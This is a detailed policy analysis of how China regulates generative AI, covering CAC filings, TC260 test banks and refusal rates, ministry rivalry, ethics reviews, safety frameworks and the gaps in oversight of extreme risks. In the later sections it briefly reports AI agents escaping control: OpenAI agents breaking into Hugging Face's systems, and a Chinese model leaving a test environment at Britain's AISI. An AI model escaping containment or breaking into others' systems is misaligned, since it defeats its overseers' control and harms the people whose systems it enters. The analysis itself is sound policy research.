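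A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then makes a second, much harder filing, which lawyers, but not the regulators, call large model registration. For this second filing, the company submits a report on its own safety tests, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

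The company also creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, where officials, or possibly contractors, try the model. Some lawyers said that provincial offices only forward the documents to Beijing, so practice may differ by province. If the authorities dislike the model's behaviour, the company adjusts it and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. No company formally fails, but the process can go on for a long time. Contact with the CAC appears to continue after launch.

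For the company's own tests, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued detailed instructions in February 2024. An English version is CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from a research centre at Georgetown University. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on November 1, 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of it. Both list the same 31 risks in five groups:

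- content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy (7)
- answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine (2)

The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Human graders check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and software checks at least another 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The developer also writes a bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The second of these banks prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

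| What is tested | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| General questions | 2,000 in the bank; 1,000 drawn for each check | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank; 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
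| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank; 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

Both documents give the same figures, but the national standard keeps the 90% pass rate among its main requirements and moves the refusal rates to an annex "for reference". Under the 2024 document, providers were also supposed to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the national standard lets providers choose the number. The whole standard is only recommended, so it is not legally enforceable, although regulators widely refer to such standards when they judge compliance, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

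Provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does, according to NetEase, a technology company cited by Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. NetEase advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. It sells compliance services, so it has some reason to recommend caution. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the national standard are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

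Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that lawyers had seen many firms only having to register their assessments, while Sheehan argued that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots. The law requires a filing rather than permission, but the CAC gets access to a model before release and can keep it offline.

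The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex (2025) reported a total of 439 by June 30, 2025. Another 233 applications built on registered models had gone through a separate process at local offices. The CAC publishes only its approvals, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering full review for high-risk models only.

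When Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, filed to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2026, it described the regulatory burden to investors. It had to comply with half a dozen or more AI-related regulations and act as a gatekeeper against information that the government considers illegal. It warned that regulators might not always find it compliant, which could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report republished in The Star. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning shows what worried Zhipu's lawyers but is weak evidence of how heavy the burden was. The listing valued Zhipu at more than $6 billion, which suggests that investors found the burden tolerable.

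The rules could have been harsher. After companies lobbied, the final generative AI rule dropped some of the draft's demands on training data.

### Political content and dangerous capability

The most serious criticism of this system is that it mostly tests whether a model produces forbidden content, and hardly tests whether the model is dangerous. Bit Wise calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the standard. The minimum question counts support this criticism. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under socialist core values and discrimination, or 850 in all, but only 20 for each of the other 14 risks, or 280 in all. The first two groups therefore get about three-quarters of the minimum questions assigned to particular risks. The keyword list and the bank of questions that a model should refuse also have to cover only those two groups.

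"Political" is slightly too narrow, because the socialist core values group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. A developer could test whether its model would help with a nerve agent under the heading of terrorism or national security, but the list doesn't require this. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its users or copies itself. The 2024 document did contain one sentence telling providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for them, and the national standard omits the sentence.

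The test's format is also wrong for such dangers. It records a model's answers to questions from a prepared list and does not require anyone to try to trick the model into misbehaving. A model can refuse 97% of forbidden questions and still be able to do everything it refused to do. A pass rate of 90% also allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be acceptable for offensive remarks but would be too lenient for instructions to make a weapon.

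California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes many deaths, whereas Chinese rules concentrate more on information control and data protection, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times. Chinese enforcement has had a similar emphasis. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against missing filings, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, unlabelled AI content and false or harmful information, according to Legal 500.

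Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that registration, test accounts and the power to delay a launch would work just as well for testing hacking ability as for testing political answers. Bit Wise similarly notes that a licensing system could become a stronger tool against future frontier risks.

The CAC appears to be starting to use its machinery this way. Under the national standard, developers should regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. The 2024 document did not mention them. A rule on humanlike AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026, focuses on psychological harm, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Sheehan reports that the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and that TC260 is using its AI safety framework to guide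 new standards.

The reply is convincing about procedure, but less convincing about which models the procedure covers. Services must register if they could influence public opinion, a criterion that makes sense for censorship but is a poor test for dangerous capabilities. The generative AI rule excludes research and development that the public cannot use, and companies selling only to other businesses face much lighter requirements. A model that could help an attacker break into a power grid might therefore stay outside the system while a harmless chatbot goes through several rounds of testing. The CAC could add hacking questions to its existing tests through a new TC260 standard. But to examine a powerful model that never reaches the public, it would need authority over research and industrial uses of AI, where MOST and MIIT have older claims.

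## How other Chinese ministries changed the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) usually drafts China's AI rules, and several other ministries co-sign the final versions. According to Sheehan, the CAC often borrows experts from institutes attached to other ministries while it drafts, then adds those ministries as signatories. Co-signing commits ministries that the CAC cannot command and increases the number of staff who can enforce the rule.

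A ministry that signs a rule can object while the text may still change. It also gets a role in the rule that it can cite later, for example to justify inspecting a company. Which ministries sign has roughly depended on the rule's subject. The market regulator signed the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, which restricts price discrimination, but not the 2022 rule on AI-generated media. The industry ministry (MIIT) and the police ministry signed both, and the science ministry (MOST) signed neither. The generative AI rules of July 2023 had seven signatories: the CAC, the economic planning commission (NDRC), the education, science, industry and police ministries, and the broadcasting regulator.

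### The April draft and the July rules

The CAC had published the draft of those rules on its own on April 11, 2023. The table compares that draft with the final text, which the seven bodies issued on July 10. The draft is in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The final text is in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

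| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and use that never reach the public are exempt |
| Filing and security assessment | Every service to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to make answers more accurate and reliable |
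| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take "effective measures" to improve it in these respects |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None of their own; existing laws still apply |
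| Development | One article in support of innovation | Equal weight for development and security; two articles on promoting AI, including chips, shared computing power and public training data |

The new accuracy duty probably mattered most to developers. Nobody can fully prevent language models from making false statements, so almost any provider would have been in breach of the draft from its first day. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a shift toward a negligence standard. The April version made any wrong answer a violation, while the July version only required providers to make a proper effort to avoid wrong answers. The retraining deadline would also have been a heavy burden, because large models are expensive to train. Removing the fine, which was at most about $14,000, would have made little difference to a large company.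 Officials kept the power to suspend a service, which companies have more reason to fear.

The change in coverage may be smaller than it looks. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft covers research and development whether or not it leads to a public service, but the Chinese sentence could also mean only research and development that does. If the narrower reading is right, the July exemption only made clear that other research and development was never covered.

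Some changes made the rules stricter. The July text added duties to report illegal content, and users who act illegally, to the authorities. It also added a clause letting the CAC have other authorities act against foreign services that break Chinese law.

### Who softened the rules

Zhang credits the other ministries with much of the change. She reads the July text as an apparent compromise in which officials who wanted to develop AI gained the upper hand over those who wanted tight control, and she describes the NDRC, MOST and MIIT as counterweights to the CAC. This is an inference from the two texts, the list of signatories and the ministries' known missions, not from a record of the negotiations.

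A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on people outside government. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments to the draft, and the final text adopted many of their suggestions. Large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes, including Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month before the draft. Companies had lobbied successfully before. The first draft of China's e-commerce law, released in 2017, had eight data protection provisions, most of which disappeared after intensive lobbying, according to Zhang.

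But the same companies had been unable to prevent the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when regulators suspended the share offering of the financial company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The leadership's priorities then changed. ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, and American export controls on chips seemed likely to keep them behind. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, leaders were ready to give up some control to close the gap, and officials may also have come to see chatbots as less of a threat. A chatbot answers one user at a time, so a slip about Taiwan does less political damage than a post that millions of people share.

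The July text contains several changes that companies had no reason to want, which help separate these explanations. The draft mentions the cyberspace authorities in five articles, for example as the body that receives security assessments and sets further requirements for training data. The July text mentions them in two, and elsewhere usually refers to "relevant departments". A new Article 16 requires the departments for eight fields, from economic planning to publishing, to supervise generative AI within their own duties. Under another new clause, existing rules on news, film, television and the arts take precedence. The July text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as one of its legal bases, and Zhang notes that MOST is the main agency responsible for that law.

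None of these changes helps companies, and they may expose companies to more inspectors. The other ministries seem to have won the changes in return for their signatures, although lawyers may simply have adapted the wording to a rule with seven issuers.

The lighter duties are weaker evidence of the ministries' influence, because the leadership's new priorities and the objections from companies and scholars could explain them even if no other ministry had signed. In September 2023, after complaints from businesses and investors, the CAC proposed relaxing its own restrictions on sending data abroad, so economic pressure could evidently influence the agency directly. That pressure may have reached the generative AI rules through the other ministries, but this is a guess.

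Co-signing also gave the ministries more influence over the rules than over the tests. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, wrote the detailed registration requirements, which set pass rates and so restored fixed numbers in place of the vague "effective measures".

### The NDRC's unpublished role

Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT's release the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The leadership never announced the decision. In one account Sheehan heard, a vice-chair of the NDRC leads a working group of agencies, but Sheehan could not confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works.

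Outsiders rely heavily on the list of signatories to judge ministries' influence. The NDRC had signed neither of the earlier AI rules, but in July 2023 it was listed second, after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment describes the NDRC as challenging the CAC's dominance, and says that signature order is one measure of a ministry's influence and affects budgets and careers. Sheehan also mentions that the NDRC was listed second. Carnegie published his earlier research on these rules, so the two accounts are probably not independent.

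The order of the names proves less than this suggests, because it seems to follow a standing order of precedence that puts the NDRC right after the lead agency whenever the NDRC signs. The July 2023 list starts with the CAC, followed by the NDRC and the agencies for education, science, industry, police and broadcasting. The September 2021 joint guidelines on algorithms, which the NDRC did not sign, list the other five in the same order. The 2026 AI ethics rules, which MIIT led, list the NDRC, education and science in that order after MIIT.

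The CAC's position varies more, perhaps because it has two names, one as a party office and one as a government agency. Under its party name, it came second in both a plan for AI in manufacturing, where it was ahead of the NDRC (CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026)), and the draft ethics rules (CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*). In the final ethics rules, it came eighth under its government name. That drop may reflect only the change of name, so the order alone is not a reliable guide to influence. The fact that the NDRC signed at all in 2023 is better evidence of its new role than its position on the list.

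The NDRC's public work is even better evidence of its influence. It leads the implementation of "AI+", a State Council plan to spread AI through the economy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it has also tried to set up reviews of how new regulations affect the economy, particularly business sentiment. If these reviews have any force, the NDRC could soften a rule without signing it. People have also told Sheehan that CnAISDA, China's association of AI safety institutions, comes under the NDRC. These roles give the NDRC influence over how strict the rules are, but not the means to test a model.

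### The 2023 reorganisation

In 2023 the leadership also moved tasks between agencies by creating the National Data Administration, under the NDRC, to make data more useful to the economy. The CAC had led on data until then, but had concentrated on regulating it rather than putting it to use. Sheehan says the new body took some of the CAC's power over data. The CAC kept at least the rules on sending data abroad. The new administration's first director came from the CAC, and Sheehan speculates that this may have been a political compromise.

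The change split responsibility for training data between two agencies. The CAC's rules govern which data a model may learn from, while an agency under the economic planner works on making more data available. The split probably favours AI developers, because the second agency's success depends on the use of data and it is likely to resist tight restrictions.

MOST gained status because it now serves a science commission chaired by Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's top leaders, but other departments took over some of its divisions and part of its authority over research funds. Zhang, writing in 2024, thought the change would strengthen MOST and saw a critical role for it in AI regulation, but its role in making domestic rules has shrunk instead. People in China told Sheehan that MOST is now meant to resemble the White House science office, which advises the president but does not regulate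 companies.

The leadership made these changes, and there is little public evidence that one ministry defeated another. Leaders' preferences could explain the changes at least as well as competition between ministries.

### The ethics review rules

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) lost the most ground to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) on ethics reviews. MOST had promoted these reviews first, and general measures on ethics committees followed in October 2023 (AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023)). But MIIT led the ten bodies that adopted a version for AI, which Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* dates to March 20, 2026. MIIT announced the final rules on April 3, 2026, and they took effect on a trial basis when issued. Sheehan's date of 2025 for these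 rules is too early.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the rules in full. They cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, such as those to human dignity, public order, or life and health. Organisations that do AI work must set up an ethics committee, and must use an outside service centre if the committee cannot do the job. The project leader submits a plan, the data sources, an explanation of how the algorithm works, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the ordinary procedure, at least five committee members meet, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. It reviews the project again, generally at least once a year.

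Three kinds of project also need a second review, by experts whom a provincial or central authority selects:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

MIIT and MOST write this list together. MOST coordinates ethics supervision across all of science, but MIIT leads on AI and interprets the rules. Other departments and the provinces supervise reviews in their own fields. The rules set no penalties, so agencies can punish a breach only under an existing law, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The rules are in force, but officials are still working out how to apply them. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme in provinces that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China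 launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

Article 26 keeps MIIT's reviewers from second-guessing the CAC. It allows a project to skip the expert review if a registration or approval system already includes ethical requirements, and it names the three fields in which the CAC runs such a system: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The exemption also reduces paperwork, which is how SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European standards bodies, explains it.

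Frontier models might not need expert review, whether or not they are released to the public. A general-purpose chatbot would most obviously need review because it can influence public opinion, but that same ability means it has to register with the CAC, and registering may exempt it from the review. A powerful model kept inside a company does not have to register. It would need expert review only if it fell into one of the three categories, and a general-purpose system designed for no particular setting might not fall into any of them.

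The ethics rules extend oversight to research that the generative AI rules leave out. Some of the review questions also come closer to concerns about loss of control than the CAC's tests do. Reviewers must consider whether users can intervene in a system's operation and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. But the rules do not require anyone to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

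The continuing reviews are weaker than the regulation of medicines, to which Geopolitechs compares them, because a medicines regulator makes the decision itself. Under the Chinese rules, the developer's own committee usually decides. Even after an expert review, the committee or service centre issues the final decision, though it must base that decision on the experts' opinion.

### The proposed AI law

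A national law could settle who is in charge, because ministries cannot override a statute. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing an AI law for the legislature, the National People's Congress. A group of scholars soon wrote their own version, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) examined that August. The government then slowed down. The Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the same push for growth that accompanied the softer generative AI rules, and says officials chose to change existing regulations gradually.

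The plan revived somewhat in 2026. In March Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's standing committee, promised more research on AI legislation, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports. In May the State Council went further and added faster work on comprehensive AI legislation to its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). China still had no general AI law when the standing committee closed its session on November 6. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that members ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not regulate Chinese developers.

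Lawmakers have been adding AI to other statutes. They amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to include provisions on AI. In August 2026 they reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). This lets each ministry keep working under its own statute.

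China has not settled who would enforce a general AI law. The law could follow Article 16 and leave each department in charge of its own field, or it could name a lead agency. If it named one, the CAC could base its claim on its registry and years of enforcement, MIIT on its technical institutes and leading role in ethics reviews, and the NDRC on its coordinating role. The leadership's reluctance to burden developers is enough to explain the law's delay, and the public evidence doesn't establish that rivalry among the three agencies is holding it up.

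## Who is responsible for extreme AI risks in China

No Chinese law makes a particular agency responsible for the most extreme AI risks, and the government has not created a new agency to evaluate them. These risks are that models could help attackers break into computer systems, help people make biological or chemical weapons, or escape human control. Asia Society says many institutions can claim part of this work and it remains unclear who is responsible. Sheehan thinks the CAC and the bodies under it are gradually taking on a role. Which account is more accurate depends on the risk.

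### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official account of these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to the announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is formally a technical document of the standards committee TC260. Both bodies come under the CAC, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the contributors also included universities, Alibaba, Huawei and the most influential government-linked technical organisations. The CAC also draws on experts from other organisations when it writes binding rules.

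The framework covers nearly thirty risks in three classes. Inherent risks, such as flawed algorithms, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as deepfakes, come from its use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies.

It also grades risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Regulators of individual sectors are supposed to adapt the grades to their own fields. Counting users makes sense for a medical chatbot, but a single user could do great harm with a model that can design a weapon. The three factors alone also don't settle how to grade a powerful model that only a few engineers use inside a company, since it could score high on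 intelligence and low on scale.

The drafters warn that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems, including through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. They propose, among other remedies, keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. That should make a model less knowledgeable about them, but it does little to stop a model from looking the material up.

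The first version of the framework already covered loss of control. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 adds that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website described a new principle in the framework as a guard against threats to human survival. The suggested countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and only on copies of the model the operator still controls, so it might well fail in the scenario the drafters describe.

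Developers do not have to follow any of this. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary one that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some precedent supports this expectation. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. But labels also help the CAC control information, so their quick arrival is weak evidence of how soon a standard on weapons might follow.

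### Two sets of standards

In spring 2026 TC260 set up Working Group 9 (WG9) on AI security. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that tests models for frontier risks. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC. Having a senior regulator oversee a group run by one of the country's leading evaluators is about as close as China has come to combining expertise with authority.

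By mid-May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). SESEC (2026) published the agenda of the group's first meeting, which lists projects on AI agents, humanlike companions, services that write code, government use of large models, training data, synthetic content, children, and the grading of AI applications. No project title mentions weapons or loss of control.

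The work on agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, deals with loss of control in a practical way. The CAC has proposed a standard for agent applications, and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile is leading the drafting. The standard would require human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, and ways to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down. Unlike the national standard for testing chatbots, it would be mandatory. Some of those involved object that nobody has clearly defined an agent, that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

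In May 2026 the CAC also issued joint guidelines on agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The same month TC260 released ethics guidelines that make human control a minimum requirement, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). All this work focuses on products. The proposed agent standard covers the design and development only of applications that carry out tasks for users, so a model that misbehaved in a laboratory experiment would probably fall outside it.

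The industry ministry, MIIT, has its own AI standards committee. MIIT's draft plan for AI industry standards, translated by CSET, set a target of at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, with the stated aim of promoting the industry's development. It is hard to tell from public sources how many of them deal with safety. A third committee, TC28, also writes AI standards, but those on its 2026 agenda that are publicly known in English concern robots, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*.

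| | TC260, under the CAC | MIIT and its institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; recommended standards for testing chatbots and for training data; ethics guidelines | Plan for AI industry standards |
| In preparation in 2026 | Mandatory standards for agents and humanlike services; grading of applications | Safety benchmark for generative models |
| Extreme risks | Named in the framework; partly covered by the planned agent standard | None named in the benchmark's published outline |

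The two sides duplicate each other most clearly in testing. In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, arguing that current frameworks were inadequate. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). TC260's test for chatbots has the same numbers of risks and categories, so MIIT's researchers have probably adopted its list of risks.

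The centre plans to test models differently from TC260. It wants to use automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unexpected inputs, and to deal with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. TC260's test does not require anyone to try to trick the model. A second tester could therefore improve the method without widening the scope. The benchmark's six themes range from content safety to privacy and do not single out weapons or loss of control.

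TC260's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, so the agencies involved do not form two hostile camps. TC260 also duplicates its own work. In the spring, WG9 had two separate projects on agent security, and the committee's data group had proposed a third standard on how agents handle data.

### The contest for a safety institute

Agencies competed more directly in 2024 over who would run a Chinese AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had announced theirs in November 2023, and the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes for November 2024. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts worried about AI safety began pressing the government to create one.

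In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for several years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not say which risks it should address. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that over the following months several groups appeared to be trying to become the national AI safety institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national research network as China's rough equivalent of an AI safety institute. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were also competing for control of the new body, but does not name them.

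None of the bidders won outright. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT, one of which is CAICT. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and the economic planning commission (NDRC) reportedly oversees it.

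Rivalry between ministries probably explains the months of delay better than it explains the association's design. Ministries that bargain for each other's consent could be expected to settle on an association like this, because every member keeps its own work and the government avoids choosing between them. But Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations, and Beijing may have copied them. If it mainly wanted a seat at international meetings, it also had little reason to pay for a new laboratory.

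Because CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, it has done little to fill the gap at home, and it does no testing itself. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. But CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door discussion on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026).

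### Who tests the models

Several of CnAISDA's members test models for extreme risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published results from its own frontier-risk evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence run evaluations too. The three institutions' tests range from checking for answers that damage China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the nature and quality of the work are sometimes unclear.

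Zeng Yi now heads a fourth tester, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts as the city's safety institute and appears to evaluate Chinese models. China also has enough people who know what to test for. Chinese scientists have built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

Chinese evaluators have less access to models than their American counterparts. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with them as CAISI does with American ones. The Chinese evaluators also don't appear to have the links with cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies, or with the police ministry, that would let them examine a model under classified conditions.

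This matters less for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model. Any laboratory can download one and test it. But by then everyone else can download it too, and nobody can recall it. An outside test of an open model is therefore much more useful as a warning about the next model than as a check on the one already released.

Developers' promises are also not a substitute for access. Sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. DeepSeek was not on the list of companies that renewed such commitments under CnAISDA that summer. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a similar international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it.

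The CAC has access that these institutions lack, at least to public chatbots, but mainly uses it to check content. WG9 brings the CAC and these institutions together, but a standards group cannot give its chairman's laboratory the right to see a model early. The CAC could do so by accepting or requiring that laboratory's tests as part of registration.

### The police and the intelligence service

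Several agencies claim responsibility for the risk of cyberattack. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, regulates the security of company networks through a graded protection system, which sets the required safeguards by a network's grade. Asia Society notes that the ministry increasingly deals with vulnerabilities created by AI and that its role overlaps with the CAC's. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. Both ministries have much more power than the research institutes.

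On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's intelligence service as minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security nationwide. The natural response to the foreign threat he described is to defend Chinese networks, which does not require checking whether a Chinese model could attack networks in other countries.

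An intelligence service may also want its country to have models that are good at finding security flaws. If so, it could test them thoroughly and keep the models and the results to itself. This is speculation about motives, but the same doubt applies to any agency that both attacks and defends computer systems.

Chinese developers drew a different lesson from the year's events. They argue that open-weight models help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them. In July OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models proved less useful, which supports the developers' case against tight restrictions. But a month later another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a test environment at Britain's AISI, which shows why an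 evaluator might want to see such a model before its release.

President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and a foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Neither statement requires Chinese developers to have a model's hacking ability tested before release.

### No owner, or a gradual takeover by the CAC

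Taking the three risks separately makes the disagreement between Asia Society and Sheehan easier to judge.

| Risk | Who examines it | What developers face | Main claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | State security ministry; research institutes | Network security rules; no known compulsory test of a model's hacking ability | CAC, police, state security |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Research institutes, chiefly the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Voluntary advice to remove sensitive training data | No ministry has clearly claimed it |
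| Loss of human control | Research institutes; TC260's working groups | Guidelines on agents; a mandatory standard in preparation | CAC |

Asia Society's argument is most convincing on biological and chemical misuse. The CAC's framework lists this danger and several institutes can test for it, but nobody with power over developers has made the testing compulsory. For cyberattacks, by contrast, several agencies have authority, and each could reasonably assume that another is checking the models.

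Sheehan's reading fits loss of control better, at least for agents. The CAC described the risk in 2024, proposed a mandatory standard in 2026, and has put a leading frontier-risk evaluator in charge of the working group. The two readings are less opposed than they look, because Asia Society describes who can act now while Sheehan describes a trend. Sheehan would be clearly right if TC260 required tests for hacking or weapons knowledge as a condition of registration, and more so if the requirement covered models that companies don't release.

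The CAC may be expanding partly in response to outside pressure. The party leadership asked for a system of AI safety supervision two months before the first framework appeared, and the spread of agents gave regulators a practical reason to write rules for them. Every ministry faced those pressures, but the CAC was the one with a standards committee and a registry ready to use. It has moved fastest on agents and companions, which reach the public as online services much like those it already regulates, and slowest on dangerous knowledge and unreleased models, where its older powers are least useful.

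## The US testing center, which has expertise but no legal power

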